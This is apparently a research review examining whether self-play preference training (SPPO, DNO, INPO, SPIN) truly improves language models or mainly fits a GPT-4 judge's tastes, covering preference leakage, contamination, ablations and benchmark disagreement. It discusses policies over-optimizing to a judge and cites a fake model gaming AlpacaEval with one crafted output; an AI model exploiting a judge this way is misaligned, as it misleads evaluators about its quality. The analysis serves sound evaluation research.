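If one language model both rates the training answers and judges the final test, a higher win rate shows that the policy has learned to produce answers that the model rates highly, but not how far people would agree with those ratings. This problem is much more serious for DNO than for SPPO, which took its training signal from PairRM. The DNO experiments so far can't distinguish better answers from answers that only match the judge's preferences.

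### Who wrote, rated and judged the answers

In the original DNO experiments, Rosset and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all four roles in the table below. Tsai and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o in their main re-run, and they also tried open-weight models as raters.

| Experiment | Outside answers in training | Who chose the winners | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | None | PairRM | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
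| DNO | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo |
| DNO re-run | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4o |
| DNO re-run, open-weight rater | Source not recorded | Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral Large 2 | GPT-4o, GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4o |

In the runs with GPT-4o as rater, GPT-4o's own answer won in 23% to 67% of the new training pairs, depending on the model and iteration. The policy therefore learned from GPT-4o's answers as well as its ratings, and either could make the policy's answers more like those the judge rates highly.

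SPPO used PairRM to pick the winning responses for training, and Wu and colleagues describe PairRM's own training data as human preferences. Unless a GPT-4 model produced some of those labels, the GPT-4 judge had no part in SPPO's training. SPPO's length-controlled (LC) gain on Mistral nearly matched DNO's on Orca-2.5, so a policy can gain that much without training on the judge's ratings.

### Preference leakage

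Language models used as judges tend to favour their own answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a less direct bias, in which a judge favours a *student*, a model trained on data from the judge or a related model. The student picks up habits of style, format and wording from the data, and the judge rewards those habits.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. Both were base models, which reduces the chance that they had already learned from another chatbot. Finally, the researchers compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, using the two models that had generated each pair's training answers as judges.

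The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge. For teachers A and B, it is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{w_{A}-\bar w_A}{\bar w_A}+\frac{w_{B}-\bar w_B}{\bar w_B}\right)$$

where $w_A$ is the win rate that A gives its own student and $\bar w_A$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. The average is 45.95%, so GPT-4o's verdict was 19.9% above it in relative terms. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives 16.9%, and the mean of the two is a leakage score of 18.4%.

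| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These scores are averages over the two benchmarks. Tsai and colleagues cite a leakage score of about 24% for cases where the judge also generated the data (top left in the table). The mean of all six scores is about 15%, and every high score involves Gemini. Three human annotators also compared the students on 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The 24% figure may therefore describe Gemini better than it describes GPT-4o, the judge in the DNO re-run.

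Leakage fell as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. The leakage score was 8.9% when GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them. Switching the judge from one GPT-4 model to another would therefore probably reduce leakage without removing it.

The judges seem to respond to style without knowing whose it is. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task named the right student 82% of the time, so the answers carried recognizable traces of the teacher. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

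Neither 24% nor 24 points should be subtracted from DNO's gain, because the score is a relative difference between two judges' verdicts on two students, whereas DNO's gain compares one model before and after training under a single judge. The training also differs. Li and colleagues got their highest scores from supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. When the teacher only labelled pairs of the student's own answers for DPO, the score was 5.2% on average and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. DNO combines the two kinds of data, with some winning answers coming from the teacher and others from the policy.

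On AlpacaEval 2.0, DNO's policy is compared with GPT-4-Turbo's own answers, so a judge biased towards its own style initially favours the opponent. This disadvantage shrinks as the policy's writing becomes more like GPT-4-Turbo's. The measured gain is then too large because the starting score was too low, not because the final score is too high.

One of Rosset and colleagues' baselines suggests that copying GPT-4-Turbo's style does little by itself to raise the win rate. They fine-tuned the starting model for four epochs on winning answers that all came from GPT-4-Turbo, and the LC win rate rose only from 10.76 to 11.62. Most of DNO's gain must have come from something else, which could be better answers or a closer fit to the kind of answers GPT-4-Turbo rates highly.

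### A different rater but the same judge

Tsai and colleagues tested part of this by replacing GPT-4o as the rater while keeping it as the judge. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated the answers for the small Llama model, and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) did so for the small Mistral model.

| Model and opponent | Gain with GPT-4o as rater, LC / raw | Gain with open-weight rater, LC / raw | Share of gain kept, LC / raw |
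|---|---|---|---|
| Llama against GPT-4o | 13.6 / 12.8 | 8.4 / 11.9 | 62% / 94% |
| Llama against GPT-4-0613 | 20.5 / 12.4 | 9.3 / 9.6 | 45% / 77% |
| Mistral against GPT-4o | 11.7 / 13.1 | 9.5 / 12.3 | 82% / 94% |
| Mistral against GPT-4-0613 | 19.8 / 19.2 | 20.3 / 20.4 | 103% / 106% |

DNO can clearly work without a proprietary model as rater. It is less clear how much of the original gain depended on having the same rater and judge. Suppose that a judge's verdicts reflect quality as people see it, $q$, plus the judge's own taste, $b$. Then

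$$\text{measured gain} = \Delta q + \Delta b$$

If the gain shrinks when the rater is changed, the new rater may have been less accurate, so the policy improved less, or its preferences may have been further from the judge's, or both. A single judge's win rate can't separate these effects. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate them for the 5.2 LC points that the Llama model lost.

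The part of the gain that remained is just as ambiguous. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs, so GPT-4o may still have supplied some of the winning answers. Llama 70B's ratings may also favor much the same answers as GPT-4o's. Li and colleagues' near-zero scores for GPT-4o and a slightly later Llama 70B suggest this, because each judge rated the other's students about as highly as the other did. If the two judges favor similar answers, replacing GPT-4o with Llama as rater removes little of $\Delta b$.

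The 62% figure also comes from a single run, which can't establish that the change of rater caused the loss. Llama kept 94% of its raw gain against GPT-4o, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the length correction, even though the run with the open-weight rater produced shorter answers on average (3,185 characters against 3,786). That run's LC win rate of 40.13 falls within the range for the three versions of full DNO that used GPT-4o as rater (37.72 to 45.32).

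A better control would keep the trained models and change the judge. Tsai and colleagues list a judge from outside the GPT family among the most important additions to their study. If a judge with different preferences also strongly favored the trained model, the win rate would be much less likely to come from fitting GPT-4o's preferences.

### Tests that should agree

If a policy had become generally more helpful, its scores should also improve on other tests of open-ended answers. The clearest mismatch is in the larger DNO run, between its results on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the two-turn MT-Bench.

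| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, LC / raw | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | MT-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.76 / 6.99 | 7.72 | 6.02 | 6.88 |
| Two more epochs of supervised training | 15.90 / 8.17 | 7.53 | 6.73 | 7.13 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 8.96 / 10.67 | 7.00 | 6.06 | 6.53 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 14.61 / 16.94 | 7.62 | 7.23 | 7.42 |
| DNO, iteration 3 | 21.81 / 26.74 | 7.74 | 6.66 | 7.21 |
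| DNO, iteration 4 | 22.93 / 29.08 | 7.54 | 6.92 | 7.24 |
| DNO, iteration 5 | 32.06 / 34.98 | 7.10 | 6.39 | 6.75 |
| DNO, iteration 6 | 33.05 / 34.38 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 6.97 |

From the second iteration to the sixth, the length-controlled win rate more than doubled while the MT-Bench average fell by 0.45. Two runs of the same method can easily differ by 0.1 or 0.2 on MT-Bench, so the overall rise from 6.88 to 6.97 could be chance, but the 0.45 fall is probably too large to be. The final model also scored below the model that had received only more supervised training.

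AlpacaEval prompts have a single turn, so the first-turn MT-Bench grades are the closest comparison, and they fell from 7.72 to 7.28. The standard DNO run clearly raised the MT-Bench average, to 7.48, but its first-turn grade also fell slightly, from 7.72 to 7.62, so the whole improvement came from the second turn. Answering a follow-up question better is a real gain, but AlpacaEval 2.0 doesn't measure it.

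Rosset and colleagues trust AlpacaEval 2.0 more than MT-Bench, partly because of how the two tests are scored. AlpacaEval's judge compares two answers directly, and the score reflects the judge's confidence. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 writes a justification and then gives a number, with no definition of what separates a 5 from a 7. These are good reasons to ignore small differences on MT-Bench, but they don't explain why first-turn grades fell when the win rate tripled.

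One possible explanation is that the training and test tasks overlap. During DNO training, GPT-4-Turbo rated the policy's answers side by side with its own, and it makes nearly the same comparison in AlpacaEval 2.0. MT-Bench is less like the training task because GPT-4 grades each answer separately.

But SPPO shows a similar split without any such overlap. Its Arena-Hard score rose in every iteration and nearly doubled, while its MT-Bench score ended almost where it began. In Wu and colleagues' run of iterative DPO, the LC win rate rose from 17.11 to 22.30 while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.51 to 7.09. Part of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the tests themselves, since a side-by-side comparison may pick up differences that barely affect a grade out of 10.

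SPPO's gain on Arena-Hard only partly corroborates its gain on AlpacaEval 2.0. Arena-Hard has different and harder questions, so it shows that the gain extends beyond AlpacaEval's prompts. But both tests use a version of GPT-4-Turbo to compare pairs of answers, so a bias specific to that judge would raise both scores.

### Do judges' preferences track anything else?

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) compared the rankings of eight leading models on four public leaderboards: Arena-Hard; Chatbot Arena, where people vote; and HELM and LiveBench, which rely on questions with known answers.

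| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Their abstract states that judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The table supports only a weaker claim, because with eight models a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Human votes also correlate only moderately with the tests that have known answers. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from the difference between preferred and correct answers, whether humans or models do the judging.

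Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to measure the effect of training more directly. It combines 19 existing benchmarks and about 152,000 test items, all with reference answers, and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They tested Llama-3-8B models before and after one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset that also supplied the prompts for SPPO and the standard DNO run. The table gives the change in each score, in points.

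| Supervised training data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Arena-Hard scores rose in all three cases while world knowledge declined slightly. Feuer and colleagues give two starting scores for the UltraChat model on Arena-Hard, 9.2 and 4.4, so its gain may be 9.4 points. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. The sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable, because win rate and accuracy measure different things. Still, a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed the loss of knowledge. None of these models went through self-play, so the result shows what can happen under preference training but doesn't establish that it happened to SPPO or DNO.

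To examine what the judge rewards, Feuer and colleagues also had it give an overall verdict and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across models, and averaged over four judges, the style score correlated at 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This does not necessarily mean that style determines the verdict, because a judge that favors an answer overall may rate it highly on everything. The scores for style, correctness and completeness did largely rise and fall together.

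They then altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. A sarcastic tone lowered the model's score by 96%, and making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. The comparison is uneven because the sarcasm affected every sentence and the error affected only one. In the published example, the altered fact is one recommendation about data formatting in a long plan for building a chatbot. Still, chatbot users might well care more about factual errors than about tone.

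Tsai and colleagues cite a more extreme result from Zheng and colleagues (2025), in which a fake model reached an LC win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same specially crafted output to every prompt. That output was a deliberate attack on the judge, and nothing suggests that SPPO or DNO learned anything similar. But the result shows that a high LC win rate alone doesn't prove quality.

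### Test prompts in the training data

A policy could also raise its win rate by training on the test prompts. Tsai and colleagues searched their UltraFeedback data for the 805 AlpacaEval instructions and found 13 of them word for word. Some matches may be inside an answer rather than a prompt, so at most 1.6% of the test prompts appeared exactly as prompts in training. Going from losing all 13 comparisons to winning them all would have raised the policy's raw win rate by only 1.6 points, while the measured gains were about 13 points.

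The search did not cover paraphrases, which could matter more, or the larger DNO run, which drew on several other datasets. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, so gains on that test warrant more caution than gains on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### The case for model judges, and the lack of human ratings

Using a model as the judge is defensible because many chatbot requests have no single right answer, and a test limited to questions that do would miss much of what makes a reply useful. Wu and colleagues call human evaluation the benchmark for quality but chose GPT-4 because human ratings are hard to scale and reproduce. AlpacaEval's close agreement with Chatbot Arena also suggests that its judge usually ranks models much as people do.

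The judge's agreement with people is less reassuring when a model was trained on the judge's ratings, because over-optimization can exploit features that the judge rates highly and people don't. This concern applies directly to DNO but only indirectly to SPPO, whose oracle may favor some of the same features as the judge.

A judge's bias can be partly corrected. Li and colleagues tested several remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared. Warning GPT-4 against favouritism did not help, but adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of similar comparisons cut its excess of errors in favour of the related model from 17.8% to 7.3%. Checking that method requires human judgments, which are missing from the main studies of SPPO and DNO, by Wu and colleagues and Rosset and colleagues. Both groups evaluated their models with GPT-4 judges and tests with fixed answers. Tsai and colleagues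 also state that they ran no human study.

A small human study could test whether people also prefer the trained model's answers. SPPO raised the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 17.11% to 28.53%, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.9. If people shared the judge's preferences, and if results against a common opponent predict head-to-head results, they would choose the trained model's answer over the starting model's about 66% of the time at equal length. With 200 blind comparisons, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish 66% from an even split.

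## Do the gains come from self-play or from repeated on-policy training?

Most of the improvement appears to come from repeated preference training on fresh answers, which does not require a game. Practical DNO is a form of iterative DPO, and in most comparisons ordinary iterative DPO achieves more than half of SPPO's gain. SPPO still leads by a few points on AlpacaEval 2.0, though probably not for the reason Wu and colleagues give. SPIN differs because its game amounts to imitating a dataset.

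### Is the loss different from DPO's?

Rosset and colleagues describe practical DNO as an iterative version of DPO and say the similarity is deliberate. Practical DNO differs in how it builds the training pairs.

Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, argues that SPPO and INPO share DPO's objective too. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The procedure starts from the margin, the difference between the scores a policy implicitly gives the preferred and rejected responses. It then lists what each method does to the margin, such as adding a term for each response, multiplying by a weight or applying a function. If the weight depends only on the prompt and the function preserves order, the loss reduces to a standard form. Two losses with the same standard form count as equivalent, meaning they rank responses the same way at the optimum. Ten of the 33 methods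 had DPO's standard form, including DPO itself, SPPO, DNO and INPO. Gaikwad warns that equivalent losses can still produce different models because their gradients differ.

The result fits practical DNO. For SPPO, however, Gaikwad starts from the same margin as DPO, but the loss that Wu and colleagues minimize has no margin and instead gives each response its own target.

To see the difference, suppose training can change the log-probabilities of a pair of responses in one of two ways. In the first, the winner's rises by 2 and the loser's falls by 2. In the second, the winner's falls by 6 and the loser's falls by 10. The gap widens by 4 in both cases. The table gives the DPO loss with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the SPPO loss with $\eta$ at 1,000, the value Wu and colleagues used.

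| Loss | Before training | Winner +2, loser −2 | Winner −6, loser −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| SPPO, estimated win rates 0.7 and 0.3 | 80,000 | 78,408 | 78,536 |
| SPPO, estimated win rates 0.8 and 0.4 | 100,000 | 98,408 | 101,736 |

DPO does not distinguish between the two changes. In the last row, SPPO's loss falls with the first change and rises with the second, so the claimed equivalence does not cover the loss SPPO uses. SPPO also fails Gaikwad's test, because the strength of its push depends on the win rates of particular responses and not just on the prompt. INPO may not belong in the group either, because it penalizes the squared difference between the gap and a fixed target, as IPO does, and Gaikwad puts IPO in a different class from DPO. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead groups SPPO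 with INPO and puts iterative DPO in a separate class.

But the middle row shows that SPPO can also behave much like DPO. Let $a$ and $b$ be the winner's and loser's log-probability ratios divided by $\eta$, and let $\hat P_w$ and $\hat P_l$ be their estimated win rates. Expanding the squares and dividing by $\eta^2$ gives

$$\text{constant} - 2\left(\hat P_w - \tfrac12\right)a + 2\left(\tfrac12 - \hat P_l\right)b + a^2 + b^2$$

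The terms $a^2$ and $b^2$ stop each response at its own target. When the log-ratios are only a few units and $\eta$ is 1,000, $a$ and $b$ are a few thousandths, so their squares hardly matter. The remaining terms push the winner up and the loser down. If the two win rates are equally far from one half, these pushes are equal, and the loss depends almost entirely on the gap between $a$ and $b$.

Wu and colleagues tested a two-response variant of SPPO that estimates both win rates from a single comparison between the winner and the loser. This makes the two targets equal and opposite, as long as PairRM's probabilities add up to one. The variant reached a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 28.26, against 28.53 for the standard version, so separate targets seem to contribute little to SPPO's score. SPPO still differs from DPO in how strongly its loss separates the two responses. In SPPO, that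 strength is proportional to PairRM's confidence, while in DPO it starts out the same for every pair and weakens as the gap between the responses grows. This difference could affect the results, but the effect would not depend on reaching an equilibrium.

### What the theory guarantees after three rounds

The convergence theorems for SPPO and DNO concern the average of all the policies, whereas the published models are single checkpoints, usually from the third round. Even for the average, three rounds are far too few for the theorems to guarantee anything useful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, give a bound with explicit constants for the update that SPPO and DNO approximate:

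$$\max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \bar\pi) - \min_{\pi} P(\bar\pi \succ \pi) \;\le\; \frac{4\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average policy after $T$ rounds, and $D$ is the largest KL divergence that any policy can have from the starting model. The left side is zero at equilibrium and cannot exceed 1. If an answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6 under the starting model, a policy that always gave that answer would have a divergence of about 100, so $D$ is at least that large. With $D = 100$, the bound is 23 after three rounds and falls below 1 only after about 1,600 rounds. Real training may converge much faster than this worst case, but the theorem does not imply that it will.

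INPO has a theorem about the final policy, which is closer to how these methods are used in practice. The theorem applies to a game with a penalty for leaving the reference model, and Zhang and colleagues note in the same 2025 paper that the result may not hold without the penalty. The games in SPPO and DNO have no such penalty. INPO's bound is also loose. If $B$ is the largest log-probability ratio that the theorem allows between a policy and the reference model, the divergence from equilibrium is at most $B$ before training starts. The theorem's bound falls below $B$ only after about $32B$ rounds.

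Rosset and colleagues point to another guarantee, that every exact DNO update, starting with the first, produces a policy the oracle prefers to the previous one. However, a policy can beat its predecessor every round without approaching equilibrium. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, a policy could move from b to a, then to c and back to b, winning each time. Tsai and colleagues add that the guarantee does not extend to the practical algorithm, which uses limited samples and filtered pairs.

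### Matched comparisons with iterative DPO

The theory does not settle the question, so the evidence has to come from experiments that compare self-play with iterative DPO from the same starting model. The table lists the LC win rates after training. ONPO (optimistic Nash policy optimization), which the 2025 paper introduces, is the successor to INPO. Largely the same group ran both sets of experiments.

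| Starting model | Source of the iterative DPO run | Starting score | Iterative DPO | SPPO | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | SPPO experiments | 17.11 | 22.30 | 28.53 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | Snorkel | 17.11 | 26.39 | 28.53 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | INPO experiments | 24.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 | 41.8 |
| Supervised Llama-3-8B | INPO experiments | 16.0 | 28.5 | 32.8 | 42.6 |
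| Supervised Llama-3-8B | ONPO experiments | – | 28.3 | 38.5 | 44.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | ONPO experiments | – | 32.0 | 33.1 | 35.3 |

In the SPPO paper's experiments, SPPO scored 24.79 after the first iteration and iterative DPO scored 23.81. The gap then widened, partly because iterative DPO fell from a peak of 24.23 in the second iteration to 22.30. Snorkel's model shows that the decline was avoidable. SPPO leads that model by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, 2.6 on Arena-Hard (23.3 against 20.7) and 0.01 on MT-Bench (7.59 against 7.58). Two training runs of the same method could easily differ by that much.

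The INPO and ONPO experiments are a fairer test of SPPO against iterative DPO, because both methods were baselines and the researchers had no stake in which scored higher. SPPO led in all four comparisons, by 3.8, 4.3, 10.2 and 1.1 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain four leads in the same direction, so SPPO probably has an advantage on this benchmark. But the size of the lead depends heavily on the set-up. Starting from the same supervised Llama model, iterative DPO scored almost the same in both papers, while SPPO scored 5.7 points higher in the ONPO paper than in the INPO paper.

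SPPO shows little advantage on the other benchmarks. Three of the four comparisons have scores for both methods. In these, SPPO's margins over iterative DPO were −0.4, 1.0 and 2.3 points on Arena-Hard, and −0.03, −0.11 and 0.16 on MT-Bench. The methods may also differ in more than their loss. In the INPO paper, Zhang and colleagues describe iterative DPO as keeping the policy close to the reference model, which SPPO does not do.

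INPO's lead over iterative DPO is larger, between 3.3 and 15.9 points. Two ablations in the INPO paper suggest that the self-play game explains only part of this lead. In the first, Zhang and colleagues replaced the preference model with a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose preferences cannot form a cycle. INPO still beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points, about two thirds of its 14.1-point lead when both methods used the preference model.

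In the second, they removed the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The LC win rate fell only from 42.6 to 41.6, still 13 points above iterative DPO. Without that penalty, INPO's loss has the same form as iterative IPO's, with the previous policy as the reference. Yet in Wu and colleagues' experiments, iterative IPO finished at 20.06, two points below iterative DPO. The two studies used different starting models, prompts and oracles, and INPO's step size was chosen by a search over five values. Whatever caused the reversal, the form of the loss alone does not determine which method scores higher.

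### Fresh answers, old answers and the supervised baseline

Iterative DPO and self-play both train on answers sampled from the current policy. To see how much this sampling contributes, Rosset and colleagues trained Orca-2.5 with DPO on only UltraFeedback's existing answers. After four epochs, its length-controlled win rate was 19.49%, compared with 22.59% for DNO. DPO without new samples thus achieved 8.7 points of DNO's 11.8-point gain in length-controlled win rate, and 11.2 points of its 18.0-point gain in raw win rate.

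They also came close to isolating the effect of iteration by pooling all the training pairs from the three DNO rounds, shuffling them and training the original model on them in one pass. The LC win rate was 18.58, four points below DNO's, and the raw win rate was 6.7 points lower. Since the pairs were the same, the drop probably comes from losing the sequence in which each policy learns from its own answers. However, the shuffled version scored higher on MT-Bench, with 7.70 against 7.48.

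Other research also supports sampling from the current policy. Tsai and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2024), who found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the data fully explains why online training beats training on a fixed dataset, and who identified on-policy sampling as the deciding factor. They also cite Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), who found that semi-online training, which updates the model that generates answers only every few steps, performed as well as fully online training and much better than training on fixed data. SPPO, DNO and iterative DPO all sample in batches this way, so the finding could explain their gains without reference to a game.

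Tsai and colleagues' own runs also suggest this. One DNO iteration gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct an LC win rate of 39.01 against GPT-4o, while three epochs of DPO on existing pairs gave it 37.02. But the DNO pairs also had newer answers and GPT-4o's ratings, so fresh sampling was not the only difference. A proper control would train repeatedly on the pairs from DNO's first iteration, with the same number of updates as the full method. Tsai and colleagues identify this experiment but did not run it.

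The gains might also come from a stronger teacher. According to Tsai and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that most of the apparent benefit of AI feedback arose because the model giving feedback was stronger than the one that had written the supervised examples, and that fine-tuning directly on GPT-4's answers worked better than the feedback pipelines they studied. A stronger teacher does not explain DNO's gains well, because four epochs of fine-tuning on GPT-4-Turbo's answers added less than one LC point. It cannot explain SPPO's gains, because SPPO used no answers from a stronger model.

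The size of DNO's gain also depends on the supervised baseline. Its LC gain is 11.8 points over the first supervised epoch, its starting model, but only 6.7 over the third. The raw gain falls much less, from 18.0 points to 16.8, because the extra supervised epochs raised the raw win rate only from 6.99 to 8.17. Over those epochs, the average answer shrank from 1,174 to 1,058 characters. How much of DNO's gain more supervised training could have produced therefore depends on how far one trusts the length correction for answers about half as long as the reference.

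### What happens when parts of DNO are removed

Tsai and colleagues removed one part of DNO at a time, training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three iterations with GPT-4o as rater and judge.

| Version | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4o | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.71 / 35.51 | 49.64 / 62.19 | 2,237 |
| Full DNO | 43.90 / 41.77 | 69.46 / 64.21 | 5,324 |
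| No gold responses | 36.97 / 40.91 | 55.36 / 66.15 | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always wins | 35.17 / 41.99 | 50.30 / 66.81 | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer won | 37.98 / 38.62 | 60.16 / 60.51 | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier iterations | 35.00 / 41.61 | 50.10 / 67.45 | 2,489 |

Each removal lowered the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o by 6 to 9 points. The version without earlier pairs started from a supervised checkpoint and finished 9.9 points below a full run from the same checkpoint. But three of the four reduced versions had raw win rates within a point of full DNO's, and the same three scored higher than full DNO against GPT-4-0613.

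In those three cases, the judge chose the reduced version's answers about as often as full DNO's, and nearly all of the LC difference comes from the length correction. The correction raised full DNO's win rate by 2.1 points and lowered the win rate of the version without gold responses by 3.9. This is surprising because full DNO wrote the longest answers, so a length correction would normally lower its win rate the most.

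One plausible explanation is that the reduced versions won mainly with their longer answers, while full DNO's wins did not depend on length. In that case, the removed parts do improve quality. Another is that the length correction may have overrated full DNO, as it can when a model's longest answers lose most often. Until someone compares the versions at matched length, the ablations do not show that any of these parts improves the answers.

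The results are also uncertain because scores varied between training runs. Full DNO's raw win rate was 48.26 in the main run and 41.77 in this run, a larger difference than any removal produced. When Rosset and colleagues kept only pairs that the teacher had won, the raw win rate fell more than the LC win rate (5.8 points versus 1.0). In the re-run, the same restriction lowered the LC win rate more (5.9 points versus 3.2).

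The version without gold responses is the closest to pure self-play, since the policy wrote every answer in its training pairs. It gained 5.3 length-controlled points, compared with 12.2 for full DNO, and 5.4 raw points, compared with 6.3. GPT-4o's answers therefore account for more than half of the length-controlled gain but only about a seventh of the raw gain.

Tsai and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, which is more informative. They ran DNO with one policy answer per prompt instead of five, so every new pair compared the policy's answer with GPT-4o's, and none compared two of the policy's own answers. The LC win rate was 44.90, slightly above the standard version's 43.90, and the raw win rate was 39.68, slightly below the standard version's. This run used about a tenth as many pairs. DNO's theory relies on a response's win rate against the policy's own output, which this version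 could not estimate. These are single runs, but they suggest that DNO can work without self-play in the literal sense.

The rating margin also mattered little. Rosset and colleagues need large margins to justify using the DPO loss in place of the exact one. In a separate set of runs, Tsai and colleagues raised the minimum margin from one point to five, which cut the number of new pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the LC win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 with no steady trend.

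### SPIN as imitation

SPIN needs a different explanation, because its winning answers come from a dataset. Li, Zhang and colleagues interpret it as adversarial imitation learning, a technique used in robotics. One player learns a reward that separates an expert's behavior from a learner's, and the learner changes its behavior to earn more of that reward:

$$\max_r \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \psi(r)$$

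Here $\pi^*$ is the distribution that produced the dataset's answers, and $\psi$ limits the reward. In SPIN, one network provides both the policy and the reward, which is the log-probability ratio between the new policy and the previous one. Li and colleagues show that with SPIN's logistic loss, the game minimizes the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. With a linear loss, it minimizes total variation, another measure of the distance between distributions.

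Both distances are smallest when the policy matches the dataset exactly, which confirms the limit that Chen and colleagues had derived. A policy that reached this limit would beat the dataset's source half the time, and more rounds of self-play would not improve it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has the same target distribution, so SPIN can outperform it by getting closer to that target. Raising the target itself requires better answers in the dataset.

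The imitation view also explains why SPIN's rule of always preferring the dataset's answer can do harm. Li and colleagues argue that when the model's answer is at least as good, the implicit reward can overfit to the misleading comparison and make training unstable. The problem grows as the model improves. By the third iteration of the original DNO run, SPIN's rule would have mislabeled most of the new pairs of policy and teacher answers, judging by GPT-4-Turbo's ratings.

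## Did the models get better at reasoning and knowledge tasks?

On tests with fixed answers, self-play training left factual knowledge almost unchanged. In nearly every experiment, it raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid repeating popular falsehoods. Its effect on arithmetic scores ranged from a gain of 12 points to a loss of 19, but much of that range may reflect how the models presented their answers rather than how well they calculated.

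### What an answer key can check

Answers graded against a key get no credit for writing style. If a policy has learned only to write in a way that GPT-4-Turbo rates highly, its win rate goes up but it solves no more word problems. Fixed answers can also reveal a loss that a judge misses, as SOS-Bench did for world knowledge after ordinary DPO.

These scores still depend on presentation, though. On five of the six leaderboard tests, the model writes nothing. The software looks up the probability that the model gives to each listed option and, on four of them, counts the likeliest as its answer. TruthfulQA instead measures how much of the probability falls on true answers:

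$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} \pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a \in \text{all options}} \pi(a \mid x)}$$

Suppose a question has one true and one false option, and the model assigns the true one a probability of 60%. If training doubles the log-odds, that probability becomes 69%. The score rises by nine points, although the model still ranks the same option first.

GSM8K is the only one of the six benchmarks that requires the model to write out a solution. The prompt contains five solved problems, and the usual scoring script accepts only a final number written after four hash signs, as in those examples, so a model that instead states the right number in a closing sentence gets no credit. The number of worked examples also varies across the benchmarks, from none for TruthfulQA to 25 for ARC, and a model given fewer examples has less guidance on the expected format.

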